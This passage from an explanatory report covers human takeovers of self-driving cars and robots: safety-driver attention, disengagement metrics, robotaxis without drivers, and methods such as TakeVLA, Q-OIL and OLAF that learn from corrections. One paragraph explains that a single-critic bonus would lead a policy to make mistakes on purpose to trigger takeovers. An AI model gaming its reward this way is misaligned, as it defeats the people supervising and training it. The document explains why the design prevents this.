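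Side tasks slow both stages of a takeover. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers whose car had drifted sideways took 1.3 seconds to put their hands on the wheel without a side task and 1.9 to 2.6 seconds with one. They then took 4.16 seconds to get back to a safe position without a side task and at least half a second longer with one.

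*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. If a warning comes very early, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a margin. This requires the software to foresee the problem. In the Tempe crash, it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for any warning to work.

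### Why attention fades

Research cited by the NTSB found that people were worse at detecting an automated system's failures when it failed less often. The NTSB calls this decline in monitoring "automation complacency" and cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

If a car needs a takeover once every 5,000 miles and averages 25 miles per hour, its operator will wait 200 hours between takeovers, or about five working weeks. Each time operators check the road in between, they find that they didn't need to, as the operator in Tempe did on her first lap.

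Better software can therefore make the car less safe than its own improvement would suggest. The rate of failures that nobody catches is roughly

missed failures = software failures × share of time the operator looks away

Suppose that early software fails once every 500 miles and its operator looks away 5% of the time. One failure every 10,000 miles then goes unnoticed. The next version fails only once every 5,000 miles, but the operator now looks away 34% of the time, as in Tempe. One failure every 14,700 miles goes unnoticed. The software has become ten times more reliable, but the car with its operator is only about one and a half times as safe. (The formula assumes that failures are equally likely whether or not the operator is looking, and that an operator who is looking always catches them.)

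When failures are rare, operators also get less practice. Drivers in the meta-analysis took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment, but a safety driver's last takeover may have been weeks ago. Simulator studies probably understate this problem, since participants may face a takeover within the hour and many expect one.

Cameras, shorter shifts and a second person can help keep operators attentive. Uber's operators already had to take a break after at most four and a half hours of driving, and tiredness did not contribute to the crash. A camera can detect that an operator is looking at a phone, but it may miss one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

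### How a takeover becomes data

A car records what its sensors detected before and during a takeover, but not why the operator took over. At Uber, two buttons appeared on a tablet for ten seconds after each takeover. The operator could press one to report that the situation could have been dangerous, or the other to report that it was harmless but the software had behaved oddly. The operator could give a supervisor a fuller account after pulling over or finishing the route.

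This sorting, or triage, matters because many takeovers contain no useful lesson about driving. An operator may take over because a sensor failed or because an ambulance is approaching. Training on a takeover caused by a sensor failure could teach the policy to swerve for no visible reason.

Engineers can then replay the recording in simulation without the person's intervention, to see what the software would have done. They can also run a newer version of the software in the same scene, as Uber did with the Tempe crash. In the simulation, Uber's September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and avoided the collision by braking more than four seconds before the impact.

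That result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the company had rewritten the software after studying this crash. Replays also become less realistic as the simulated car departs from what the real car did. If the real car braked and the driver behind braked in response, the driver behind still brakes in the replay even when the simulated car speeds up.

What engineers do after the replay depends on how the software works. Uber's software had separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning a route. Its engineers changed the rules in those parts so that the car kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer waited a second before emergency braking. They used the crash to find the faults, but they did not need a recording of anyone driving correctly. An end-to-end policy has no such rules to edit, so engineers have to change its behaviour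 through training.

#### Learning from the second before a takeover

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving VLA on takeovers with a method called TakeVLA. The model first briefly describes in words what it should do and why, then outputs a path and speed. It started from *SimLingo* (2025), a driving model trained to imitate an expert.

The "expert" who took over was a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data, so the experiment involved no human safety drivers. The program took control in three situations:

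- The expert would have slowed behind another vehicle, but the model failed to do so for half a second.
- The car would hit something within a second if nothing changed speed or direction.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic after missing chances to change lanes.

Each takeover lasted 2.5 seconds, and the model trained on the expert's driving during that time. To avoid teaching the last-moment braking that RLIF was also designed to prevent, TakeVLA adds the second before the takeover to the training data. Nobody was driving correctly during that second, so there is no action to copy, but the software does know what went wrong next. It gives the model a sentence to learn, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The training loss is

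loss = language error + (1 − m) × driving error

where m is 1 for the second before a takeover and 0 otherwise. During that second, the model therefore learns what it should have written but not how it should have steered. The method relies on the model's driving to follow its words.

The last stage uses reinforcement learning in scenes reconstructed from the takeovers. The model proposes eight responses to the same scene, and a simple simulator plays out the next two seconds for each. At every step, a response loses reward for its distance from the expert's path, and it loses another 30 if the car overlaps another vehicle. Training then makes the better responses more likely. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so the model can't learn how they would react to it.

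The researchers tested TakeVLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The benchmark's driving score combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for infractions.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed in time without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Plus takeover data | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
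| Plus more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Plus the second before each takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |
| All of these, after three rounds | 89.72 | 73.73% | 8.08 s |

The final score is 4.93 points above SimLingo's, but adding takeover data alone, in the first round, contributed only 1.43 of those points. Even that gain may come partly from additional training, which the baseline didn't get. Time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the road users ahead if nobody changed speed. It rose most when the last second before each takeover was added to the data, as the method was designed to achieve.

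The baseline score comes from the researchers' own rerun. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists SimLingo at 85.07 and a simpler version of it at 85.94. Against those scores, TakeVLA's lead shrinks to 4.65 and 3.78 points. The lead is still clear, but the individual steps of about half a point are not much larger than the difference between two evaluations of the same model.

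It's also unclear how much the words contribute. *SimLingo* reports no statistically significant improvement in driving when the model writes a commentary first. TakeVLA's longer time to collision suggests that words can help when they come from actual mistakes, but a direct test would need to compare TakeVLA with a model trained on the same scenes without words.

The best mix took 20% of its training examples from takeover data and the rest from ordinary driving. Training only on takeover data gave the lowest scores. Time to collision stopped improving after the first round, and Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the expert could use information that the model's single front camera didn't show. A human safety driver can have the same advantage, for example by looking in the mirrors.

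### Why counting takeovers measures safety badly

Every takeover is a disengagement, the industry's term for the end of a stretch of automated driving. California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements, but miles driven per disengagement is a poor basis for ranking the companies on safety.

A company's disengagement rate depends heavily on where its cars drive. The company can improve the rate by moving its tests from a city centre to quiet suburban roads, without changing the software. The rate also depends on operators' instructions. If one company tells operators to step in at the first doubt and another tells them to wait until a collision is close, the more careful company will report more disengagements.

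An inattentive operator also improves the figure, because mistakes the operator doesn't notice aren't recorded. The operator in Tempe took control 19 minutes before the crash, when the software signaled that it was disengaging, and again 0.02 seconds before impact. A simple count treats these as two events of the same kind. Takeovers also don't always make things safer. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

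Software changes can also directly lower the number of disengagements. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) describes one such change to Tesla's driver-assistance software. The software used to hand control to the driver immediately after certain errors, but now it keeps trying to recover by itself. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human takeovers, such errors occurred twice, and the software recovered both times. The older version would have disengaged twice.

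Some of that improvement is real, since the car did recover. But a count can't distinguish a retry that fixes a harmless error from one that uses up the last few seconds when a person could have helped. An owner who sees the software recover several times may also become less ready to take over when it doesn't.

Even if the count of zero takeovers is accurate, it is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because the drive was about 2,800 miles long. If takeovers happen at random, a system that needs one every 930 miles or so would still complete that distance without one about 5% of the time. The drive therefore can't rule out that the system is far less reliable than a competent human driver.

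A more useful measure would be how bad the outcome would have been without each takeover, estimated by replaying the event in simulation. The estimate depends on the quality of the simulator, and it still misses mistakes that nobody noticed. Crashes per mile avoid some of these problems, but serious crashes are so rare that a small test fleet may need years to produce a reliable rate.

### Taking the person out of the car

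In January 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis in Austin were carrying passengers without a safety monitor in the car. Hurd reported that monitors were now following in chase cars, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that no one had officially confirmed what the second car was for. It could have been there to check the taxi's driving, to step in remotely, or both. Someone in a following car can't reach the taxi's brake pedal, so without a remote link the most they can do in an emergency is call for help.

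*Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August the fleet appeared to be driving without this supervision. However, someone could still be monitoring a taxi over a network even when no car is following it.

Uber took a more gradual route with Nuro, which makes the driving software, and the carmaker Lucid. Uber employees had been able to book rides in the San Francisco Bay Area since April, always with a safety driver. Electrek reported that California then gave Nuro a permit to test without a safety driver in two counties, by day or night, at up to 45 miles per hour. The Tempe car was travelling at that speed when it approached the pedestrian.

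The partners announced on 24 November that driverless tests had begun. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that the tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, with a fleet of more than 100 cars. Before that, Nuro had tested cars with nobody aboard on a closed track in Las Vegas, in scenarios that included pedestrians crossing and vehicles failing to give way. Employees will ride first, and the public launch has moved from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. In Houston, the partners still test with a human operator at the wheel.

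Without a safety driver, a car no longer depends on that person's attention, but it also stops producing recordings of someone in the car showing what to do next. Engineers can still use near-misses, hard braking and calls to remote staff to find where the software struggled. For examples of better driving, they need other sources, such as cars that still have operators, or an expert program in simulation like the one TakeVLA used.

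Passengers lose a way to correct the car as well. BGR reports that if a passenger in one of Tesla's taxis pulls on the steering wheel, the software ignores it. This makes sense when the passenger is drunk, frightened or wrong about what the car is doing, but it also stops a passenger who has noticed a real danger from steering away from it. Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Tesla has also announced rides in Austin and Dallas in its Cybercab, a taxi designed without a steering wheel.

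GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes controls that let passengers in the Lucid taxis contact support or ask the car to pull over. A screen also shows the reason for some of the car's behaviour, such as when it is waiting for pedestrians, but passengers can't use the controls or the screen to show the car how to drive.

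## What happens when the robot is faster or better than its supervisor

Physical corrections and takeovers rely on a person noticing a mistake in time, seeing enough mistakes to teach from, and knowing a better move. These conditions become harder to meet as robots get faster, more reliable and more skilful.

### What happens during one second of delay

The phone-charging robot in Zhao and colleagues' experiments runs 30 commands a second in chunks of 10. If its supervisor takes one second to react, the robot executes 30 commands, or three chunks, before the takeover starts. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 20 centimetres in that time, or 40 centimetres if the robot runs twice as fast.

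Most learned policies still move slowly because they copy the pace of their demonstrations. According to *VOLT* (2026), experts usually demonstrate slowly to avoid mistakes, and a policy that learns directly from them can't go any faster. Since 2025, several groups have worked on removing that limit.

Playing the same commands faster works badly when a task needs precision. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubled the command rate of a policy trained on ordinary teleoperation. Its success rate fell from 55% to 15% at putting a battery into a remote control, but only from 90% to 85% at clearing a table.

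A robot arm lags further behind its commands when it moves faster, so it ends up in positions that the training data doesn't contain. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the policy to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations, not the ones the operator commanded. A stiffer controller follows those positions closely, and the software slows the arm for delicate movements such as grasping.

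The robot's own computing time also limits its speed. While the policy computes a new chunk, the arm has to keep moving on what is left of the old one. Each command must therefore last longer than

delay / (H_p − H_c)

where H_p is the number of commands in a prediction and H_c is the number it shares with the previous chunk. With a delay of 0.24 seconds, 16 predicted commands and 4 shared ones, each command must last more than 0.02 seconds, so the robot can't exceed 50 commands a second.

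On real robots, SAIL's largest speedup over the demonstrations was 3.26 times, for wiping a whiteboard. But it succeeded in only 7 of 10 runs at that task, while a policy that was sped up without SAIL's other changes succeeded in 9. At stacking cups, SAIL succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs.

Later work has made fast cup stacking much more reliable. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how fast people move a gripper along a given stretch of path, then used it to retime all their demonstrations to the pace of the quickest quarter. The resulting policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as the slower policy. A policy trained on the quickest quarter alone succeeded in 9.

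*DemoSpeedup* (2025) speeds up parts of the demonstrations and reports policies that run up to three times faster, sometimes with higher success because a shorter run contains fewer decisions. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the speed during the run, balancing speed against success.

A one-second delay uses up 17% of a 6.02-second run and 29% of a 3.50-second run. Yao and colleagues also trained a robot to toss a ball from one hand and catch it with the other in 1.85 seconds. The robot succeeded in half of its trials. People couldn't do the task by teleoperation, but they could teach it by holding the robot's arms by handles and moving them directly. But a supervisor who needs a second to react to a bad throw has no time to save the catch.

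### What a slower takeover teaches

Suppose a robot can regrasp a cup in two seconds, but its operator takes four. Behavioural cloning copies the operator's timing as well as the path, so the policy will tend to slow down whenever it sees similar images. The slowdown is concentrated in difficult moments, because people take over then and many methods give those moments extra weight.

Some of the human's slowness is useful, since *VOLT* and SAIL also avoid rushing grasps and insertions. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), operators succeeded at a precise insertion only about 40% of the time with the default controls. With the controls scaled down so that the same hand movement moved the robot less, they succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts, and even took less time to collect corrections.

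The recording doesn't show whether an operator moved slowly because the task required it or because they couldn't go faster. Retiming might help here. The method of Moon and colleagues sets the time for reaching a point s on the path as

t(s) = ∫ ds / v(s)

where v is the predicted speed. Only movement advances this clock, so pauses disappear. If a 30-centimetre correction took four seconds, and the predicted speed is 20 centimetres a second, the retimed version takes 1.5 seconds. They used this on complete demonstrations, though, not takeovers, and it keeps the operator's path, so any unnecessary detour stays in.

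Retiming also can't add experience that the operator never had. Arachchige and colleagues saw a fast simulated robot throw a can out of its workspace because the can had gained too much momentum. An operator who moves the can slowly never has to deal with that momentum, so they can't show how to recover from it.

A policy learns less from late takeovers, even when the person's movements are perfect. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a computed expert. Policies trained with long takeover delays ended their runs early about three times as often as those trained with short delays.

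### Slowing down, pausing and rating the delay

A person can correct a robot's speed without matching it. In *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), the operator holds a throttle while the policy runs, speeding the robot up when the run is going well and slowing it down when they expect a failure. A model learns from these adjustments overnight, and the operator starts the next day from the new, higher speed. If the throttle allowed 20% more speed each day, and the operator used all of it, the robot would be about 2.5 times as fast after five days. The operator is still correcting the robot through action, but can change only its speed and has to anticipate failures.

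Pausing gives the person time to work out what went wrong and take over at their own pace. It doesn't undo what happened before they pressed the button, although *Genie Centurion*'s rewind can return the arm to where it was a few seconds earlier. A faster robot also needs more room to stop, because the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, an arm stops in 2.5 centimetres from half a metre per second and in 10 centimetres from one metre per second.

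Zhu and colleagues instead have people rate how late each takeover was, which they can do after all the data is collected. A 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the takeover came too late to keep the run from ending. The software uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover rated 3 must have been worse than an uninterrupted stretch from a run rated 2. But it can't be ranked against an uninterrupted stretch from a run rated 4, because the person may have let more mistakes pass in that run. A network learns from these comparisons to assign a cost to each action, including those before the takeover.

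In a simulated highway task with human supervisors, crashes and other driving errors ended 34% of this method's runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of the gain came from extra runs that nobody supervised, but without them the failure rate was 50%, still lower than HG-DAgger's. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout and an intersection. The person still corrects the car by acting, but the rating is a judgement about the run, closer to a verbal comment than to a takeover.

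### When failures are rare

If a robot fails once an hour, collecting 100 corrections takes 100 hours of supervision. If it fails once every 1,000 hours, the same 100 corrections take 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 such robots running around the clock could produce 100 failures in about four days, so the data need not run out. But if each robot has its own supervisor, the company still pays for 100,000 hours of supervision.

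At $30 an hour, that comes to $3 million, or $30,000 per correction. If supervisors look away 34% of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, each failure they catch costs about $45,000. Continuous supervision is therefore worth paying for only if the average failure would do more damage than that, as a car crash could but a dropped coffee cup would not.

Most robot arms are still far from being faster or better than their supervisors. The 13-hour espresso run by Amin and colleagues may have included failures. A robot that made an espresso every 200 seconds, the time limit in their tests, and failed at one in ten would fail almost twice an hour. At that rate, corrections are still easy to collect.

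Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of what to do after a mistake. *RaC* (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used robot dataset. Only 3.68% of the episodes included a recovery, in which the robot gets back to a familiar position, and 16.58% included a correction, which completes the interrupted step. To collect more of both, *RaC* has the operator respond to each failure by recording a recovery and then a correction before ending the run.

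Engineers could also rebuild a recorded failure in simulation and have people take over there, so nobody would need to watch the original run. If ten people corrected each failure, ten failures would yield 100 corrections. But these would be much less varied than corrections of 100 different failures, and their usefulness would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the scene. Without a simulator, a person can only label the recording with better actions, and people are bad at choosing actions whose effects they can't feel.

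#### Letting a monitor stop the robot

If an automatic monitor stops the robot, a person can come later and correct it from where it stopped. At five minutes per visit, 100 failures would take about eight hours of human work instead of 100,000 hours.

False alarms add to this. Suppose the monitor stops the robot unnecessarily once every ten hours. Over 100,000 hours, it would make 10,000 false calls and at most 100 real ones. Answering them all would take about 840 hours, still less than 1% of the time standing supervision would take, but with so few real calls, people may stop checking carefully. The monitor will also miss some failures, and nobody will correct those.

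*UniIntervene++* (2026) has a learned agent decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control. A person can still step in for safety. The agent reduces the need for human supervision during training, but most corrections then come from software, and the person has less influence over how the robot behaves.

### When a takeover makes things worse

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured how much people's takeovers helped. Eight people supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. For each takeover, the researchers estimated how many steps a well-trained reference policy would have needed to finish the task before and after it:

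progress = (steps left before − steps left after) / length of the takeover

If a 20-step takeover begins 50 steps from the goal and ends 40 steps away, progress is 0.5. If it ends 55 steps away, progress is −0.25. In the study, 30.1% of takeovers had negative progress, meaning they left the robot further from the goal.

Some of those takeovers may still have been worthwhile, because the robot might have lost even more ground alone. Comparing the human's individual actions with the robot's tests this more directly. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person.

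These figures depend on the reference policy, which may undervalue a good solution that differs from its own. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the policy has learned to grasp it from the right. The robot was also still learning, so the study doesn't show what happens when people supervise a robot that is clearly better than they are.

A rough calculation shows how takeovers could start to do harm as a robot improves. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. Its supervisor takes over in 40 of those and in 100 others that the robot would have completed, and completes the task in 80% of these takeovers. The supervisor saves 32 runs and spoils 20, so failures fall from 50 to 38. If a better robot fails in only 10 runs, and the supervisor takes over in 8 of those and in 100 that the robot would have completed, the supervisor saves about 6 runs and still spoils 20,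 so failures rise from 10 to about 24.

In general, if the supervisor succeeds in a share s of takeovers, and a share q of takeovers are necessary, takeovers reduce failures only when

q > 1 − s

If s is 0.8, takeovers do harm unless at least a fifth of them are necessary. If s is 0.4, as in the insertion task with the default controls, at least three-fifths must be necessary. The example assumes that people keep interrupting good runs as often as before. They may well interrupt less as they come to trust the robot, but they are then likely to miss more real failures too.

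Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled. Stalling is a sensible sign that a clumsy robot needs help, but a better robot might pause to line up a difficult grasp, or take a route its supervisor doesn't recognise, and prompt takeovers it doesn't need.

### Methods that let the robot outgrow its supervisor

A policy that only copies its supervisor will also copy harmful takeovers. Q-OIL uses takeovers as hints about what to try, while a separate reward for completing the task determines what works. It trains two critics, with these targets:

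Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward and b is a bonus for steps under human control. The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it tries the kinds of actions people showed it. It also copies those actions directly, with a small weight. As takeovers become rarer, a smaller share of the data includes the bonus, and the task reward matters more.

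Both critics use the task critic to estimate future reward, so the bonuses don't spread back to the mistakes that led to a takeover. With a single critic, they would. If the bonus b is 0.1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 50 steps, the step before the takeover would gain about 3.9 from future bonuses. Completing the task earns only 1, so the policy would learn to make mistakes that lead to takeovers.

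Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying the takeovers, in tests that adjusted the output of a pretrained VLA. At putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 test runs and the other method in none. At pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, from only ten runs each. Q-OIL also needed less human control during training. In simulations with perfect experts, most methods did well, including HG-DAgger. Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the experts were poor.

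Another option is to take over less often. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the first three to five episodes and then let the robot explore, even when it goes badly off course. After five failures in a row, the operator completes one more episode. This advice is based on the researchers' experience, not a controlled comparison, and it works only if failures are harmless.

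Reducing takeovers isn't a reliable goal either. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft that can avoid interventions by landing well or by never approaching the ground. The paper's method uses the policy's earlier behaviour as further evidence of what the task requires.

Q-OIL can improve on its supervisor's movements because its reward doesn't depend on them, but someone still has to define success. In its pen-sorting task, a classifier detected whether the pen was in the bowl. People can still guide a robot more skilful than they are by judging its work rather than physically correcting it or taking over.

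### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Reviewing a plan in advance avoids the problem of reaction time, but only if each plan covers a long enough period. If the robot plans in chunks of a third of a second, a two-second check before each one would make the task take seven times as long. A ten-second check of a five-minute plan adds only about 3% to the time. The person can therefore review the order of the steps or the overall route, but not every motor command.

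If the person drags a planned path to a new position, they are still correcting by action. If they choose between "yes" and "no", as a remote assistant does when a car asks whether it may cross the centre line, they are approving. If they type "go round the other side", they are giving an instruction. The other alternatives to an immediate takeover differ in the same way:

| Alternative | What the person does | Kind of input | Can it change the current run? |
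|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slows the robot down or speeds it up | Action, for speed only | Yes, if they see trouble coming |
| Pause or rewind | Takes over from a stationary robot | Action | Yes, if the robot can stop |
| Automatic stop | Takes over later | Action | Yes, if the robot can wait |
| Simulated replay | Controls a copy of the robot | Action | No |
| Rating a recording | Judges how late or how good the behaviour was | Judgement | No |
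| Plan review | Approves, rejects or changes the plan | Approval, instruction or action | Yes, if the plan shows the problem |

A person reviewing a robot's plan doesn't need to be as skilful as the robot, but they do need to understand the plan. They may reject a better route because it looks worse to them, and the same misjudgement can lead to unnecessary takeovers. Reviewing a plan also can't catch mistakes that happen only when the robot carries it out, such as a slipping grip.

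### Tasks with no safe pause

Whether a robot can stop safely may change several times within one task, and a monitor needs to take that into account. An arm holding a cup above a table can usually stop and wait, but it can't stop halfway through pouring coffee without spilling it, or halfway through a toss.

On a motorway, stopping can be dangerous. At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 64 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, plus the distance it covers before anyone reacts. Even if it stops in time, it is then standing in a lane of fast traffic. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs low.

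These robots must be able to reach a state where they can wait, such as stopped on the hard shoulder or circling at a safe height, without help, because the person may not understand the situation in time. People can still teach these manoeuvres by demonstrating them in a simulator or on a test track, and can use a recorded failure to improve them afterwards. During the emergency itself, a person may be able to do no more than choose where an aircraft should land.

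## What actions can say and what words can say

People can also correct a robot without touching it or its controls, by approving a plan, rating a takeover or typing "go round the other side". Comparing these inputs with pushes and takeovers requires a common measure of how much each reveals about what the person wants.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating every correction as a choice from a set of options. Someone who pushes an arm to the left could have pushed it to the right or left it alone. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it run. Each option stands for something the robot might do, so the robot can compare what the person chose with what they passed over. The probability that the person chooses option c is

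P(c | r) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where r is the reward function the person has in mind, R(c) is the average reward of the behaviours that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how reliably people pick a good option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best one. Losey and colleagues use the same kind of model for pushes.

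What an option stands for depends on the kind of correction:

- A push stands for the planned path, bent smoothly through the point where the person moved the arm.
- Switching the robot off stands for following the path up to that moment and then staying put.
- A sentence stands for every path that is consistent with it, all equally likely.

Jeon and colleagues don't list takeovers, but one could count as a demonstration that starts where the robot left off.

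### One push with three explanations

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table and can pass on the left, through the middle or on the right. Today there is a laptop in the middle, and the arm is about to pass over it. A person pushes the arm to the left. They may want it to avoid laptops, avoid that spot, or keep left.

Suppose a path has a reward of 1 if it does what the person wants and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 4. Each good path then adds e⁴, or about 54.6, to the sum in the formula, and each bad path adds 1. If the person wants the arm to keep left, only the left path is good, and the probability of a push to the left is 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1) = 0.96. If they want it to avoid the laptop or the spot, the right path is also good, so the probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6 + 1) = 0.50.

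A robot that considered the three explanations equally likely before the push now gives "keep left" a probability of 49% and the other two 25% each. (If something had blocked the right side, the push would have favoured none of them.)

If the person was trying to keep the arm away from the laptop, the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion. The next day the laptop is on the left, and the arm keeps left and heads straight over it. This time the person pushes the arm into the middle. Only "avoid laptops" explains both pushes, and its probability rises to 92%. Actions can therefore teach a rule, but in this case the robot has to make a second mistake first.

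The person could instead have said "never pass over electronics" on the first day. Suppose they were choosing between that sentence, "avoid the middle" and "keep left", with both days' layouts in mind. If they want the arm to avoid laptops, every path allowed by the sentence about electronics is good, so its average reward is 1. The average is 0.75 for "avoid the middle", because half of the paths it allows on the second day cross the laptop, and 0.5 for "keep left". They would then choose the sentence about electronics with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + e²) = 0.67. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.16 for someone who wants the arm to avoid the spot and 0.04 for someone who wants it to keep left.

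| What the person wants | After one push | After both pushes | After the sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid laptops | 25% | 92% | 77% |
| Avoid this spot | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Keep left | 49% | 6% | 5% |

The sentence "never pass over electronics" is more useful than a single push mainly because it still applies when the layout changes on the second day. In the first day's layout, that rule and "avoid the middle" allow exactly the same paths, so the robot couldn't tell from a push which one the person meant. The sentence also covers phones and cameras, though only if the robot can recognise them. Pushes around laptops, however many, wouldn't show whether the rule includes those objects.

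However, the sentence doesn't specify a path, distance, speed or force. On the first day, paths to the left and right satisfy it equally well, even if the person is sitting on the right and doesn't want hot coffee passing close by.

The formula can also account for what the person didn't say. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would probably have said that instead, so standing still is the wrong response.

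### What each kind of correction conveys

The same comparison applies to other things a person might want to convey about the cup:

| What the person wants to convey | By acting | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Shows it directly | Gives a rough direction, such as "a bit to the left" |
| Force | Shows it, if the robot can measure force | "Gently" leaves the amount open |
| Timing | Shows it, along with any hesitation | Can give a condition, such as "wait until I sit down" |
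| Goal | Shows it if the person finishes the task | Names it |
| Prohibition | Shows one avoided case at a time | "Never pass over electronics" |
| Exception | Needs examples of both the rule and the exception | "Unless the cup is empty" |
| Reason | Leaves the robot to guess | "A spill would ruin it" |
| Cases not yet met | Depends on how the policy generalises | Covers them, if the robot understands the words |

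A reason can replace several rules. A robot told that a spill would ruin the laptop could infer that it can carry an empty cup nearby but should keep a full vase away.

Some verbal corrections are less useful. *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks* (Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh, 2023) studies the reverse situation, where a language model corrects a person who is learning to draw or steer. It describes a trade-off between general remarks such as "that was okay, try again", which fit any task but don't help the learner improve, and specific ones such as "wider grip on the handle-bars", which help but apply only to riding a bicycle. It also cites a 2020 study by Sumers and colleagues, in which language conveyed more nuanced concepts than demonstrations did in a cooperative teaching game.

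### Typed remarks in place of takeovers

In OLAF, a system by Liu and colleagues, users correct the robot with words rather than by taking over. They stop it and type what it should have done. After each run, GPT-4 receives the remark, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of small movements, each in a single direction. It picks the movement that best fits the remark, and the software adds that movement to the robot's actions in the moments before the stop.

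Liu and colleagues tested several versions on four simulated tasks. These are the averages across the four:

| What the policy trained on | Average success |
|---|---|
| The robot's own actions, unchanged | 46.0% |
| Actions changed without using the remark | 55.4% |
| Actions changed using a short remark, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
| Actions changed using a detailed remark, which also gave a direction | 63.8% |

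More than half of the gain from detailed remarks remained when the researchers removed the remarks. GPT-4 then had to choose a movement from the task and the positions alone, but the user had still pressed a button to stop the robot, which marked the actions that needed changing. Much of the improvement therefore came from the button press and GPT-4's guess. Adding a short remark that gave only a goal improved the result by just two more points.

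Takeovers worked better than remarks on the same tasks. The takeover methods HG-DAgger and Sirius averaged 79.5% and 87.4%, and adding OLAF's altered actions to Sirius raised its average only to 88.3%. The comparison somewhat favours takeovers, because a PhD student with robotics experience did the takeovers, while an undergraduate with no robotics experience typed the remarks. A takeover also records a complete recovery, whereas a remark changes only the few moments before the stop.

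On a real arm, policies trained with both remarks and takeovers succeeded in 73.5% and 70.6% of trials on two tasks. Policies that copied the whole recording without changing the robot's mistakes succeeded in 35.3% and 52.9%. Some of that difference probably comes from no longer copying the mistakes, and Sirius avoids copying them without using words.

### Words depend on skills the robot already has

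In *Yell At Your Robot*, spoken remarks work only if the lower-level policy can carry them out, which it learned to do from people's actions. Operators teleoperated the robot while describing each movement into a microphone. When they later watched the policy run and wished they could tell it to adjust its gripper, they demonstrated that adjustment too. The bag-packing data eventually contained about 1,200 different instructions.

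People without a background in computer science or robotics then corrected the robot by voice. Across three long tasks, Shi and colleagues report a success rate 20% higher than the original policy's, with spoken corrections as the only additional training signal. Each evaluation had 20 trials. The corrections were also useful before steps that the robot couldn't undo, such as when a person told it to change the angle of a scoop before pouring nuts onto the table.

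The robot often failed even when a person told it what to do, so Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from a better lower-level policy. If a robot can't work a sponge into a bag, a clearer instruction won't help much, but a person who takes over can show it how.

### Typed phrases compared with teleoperation

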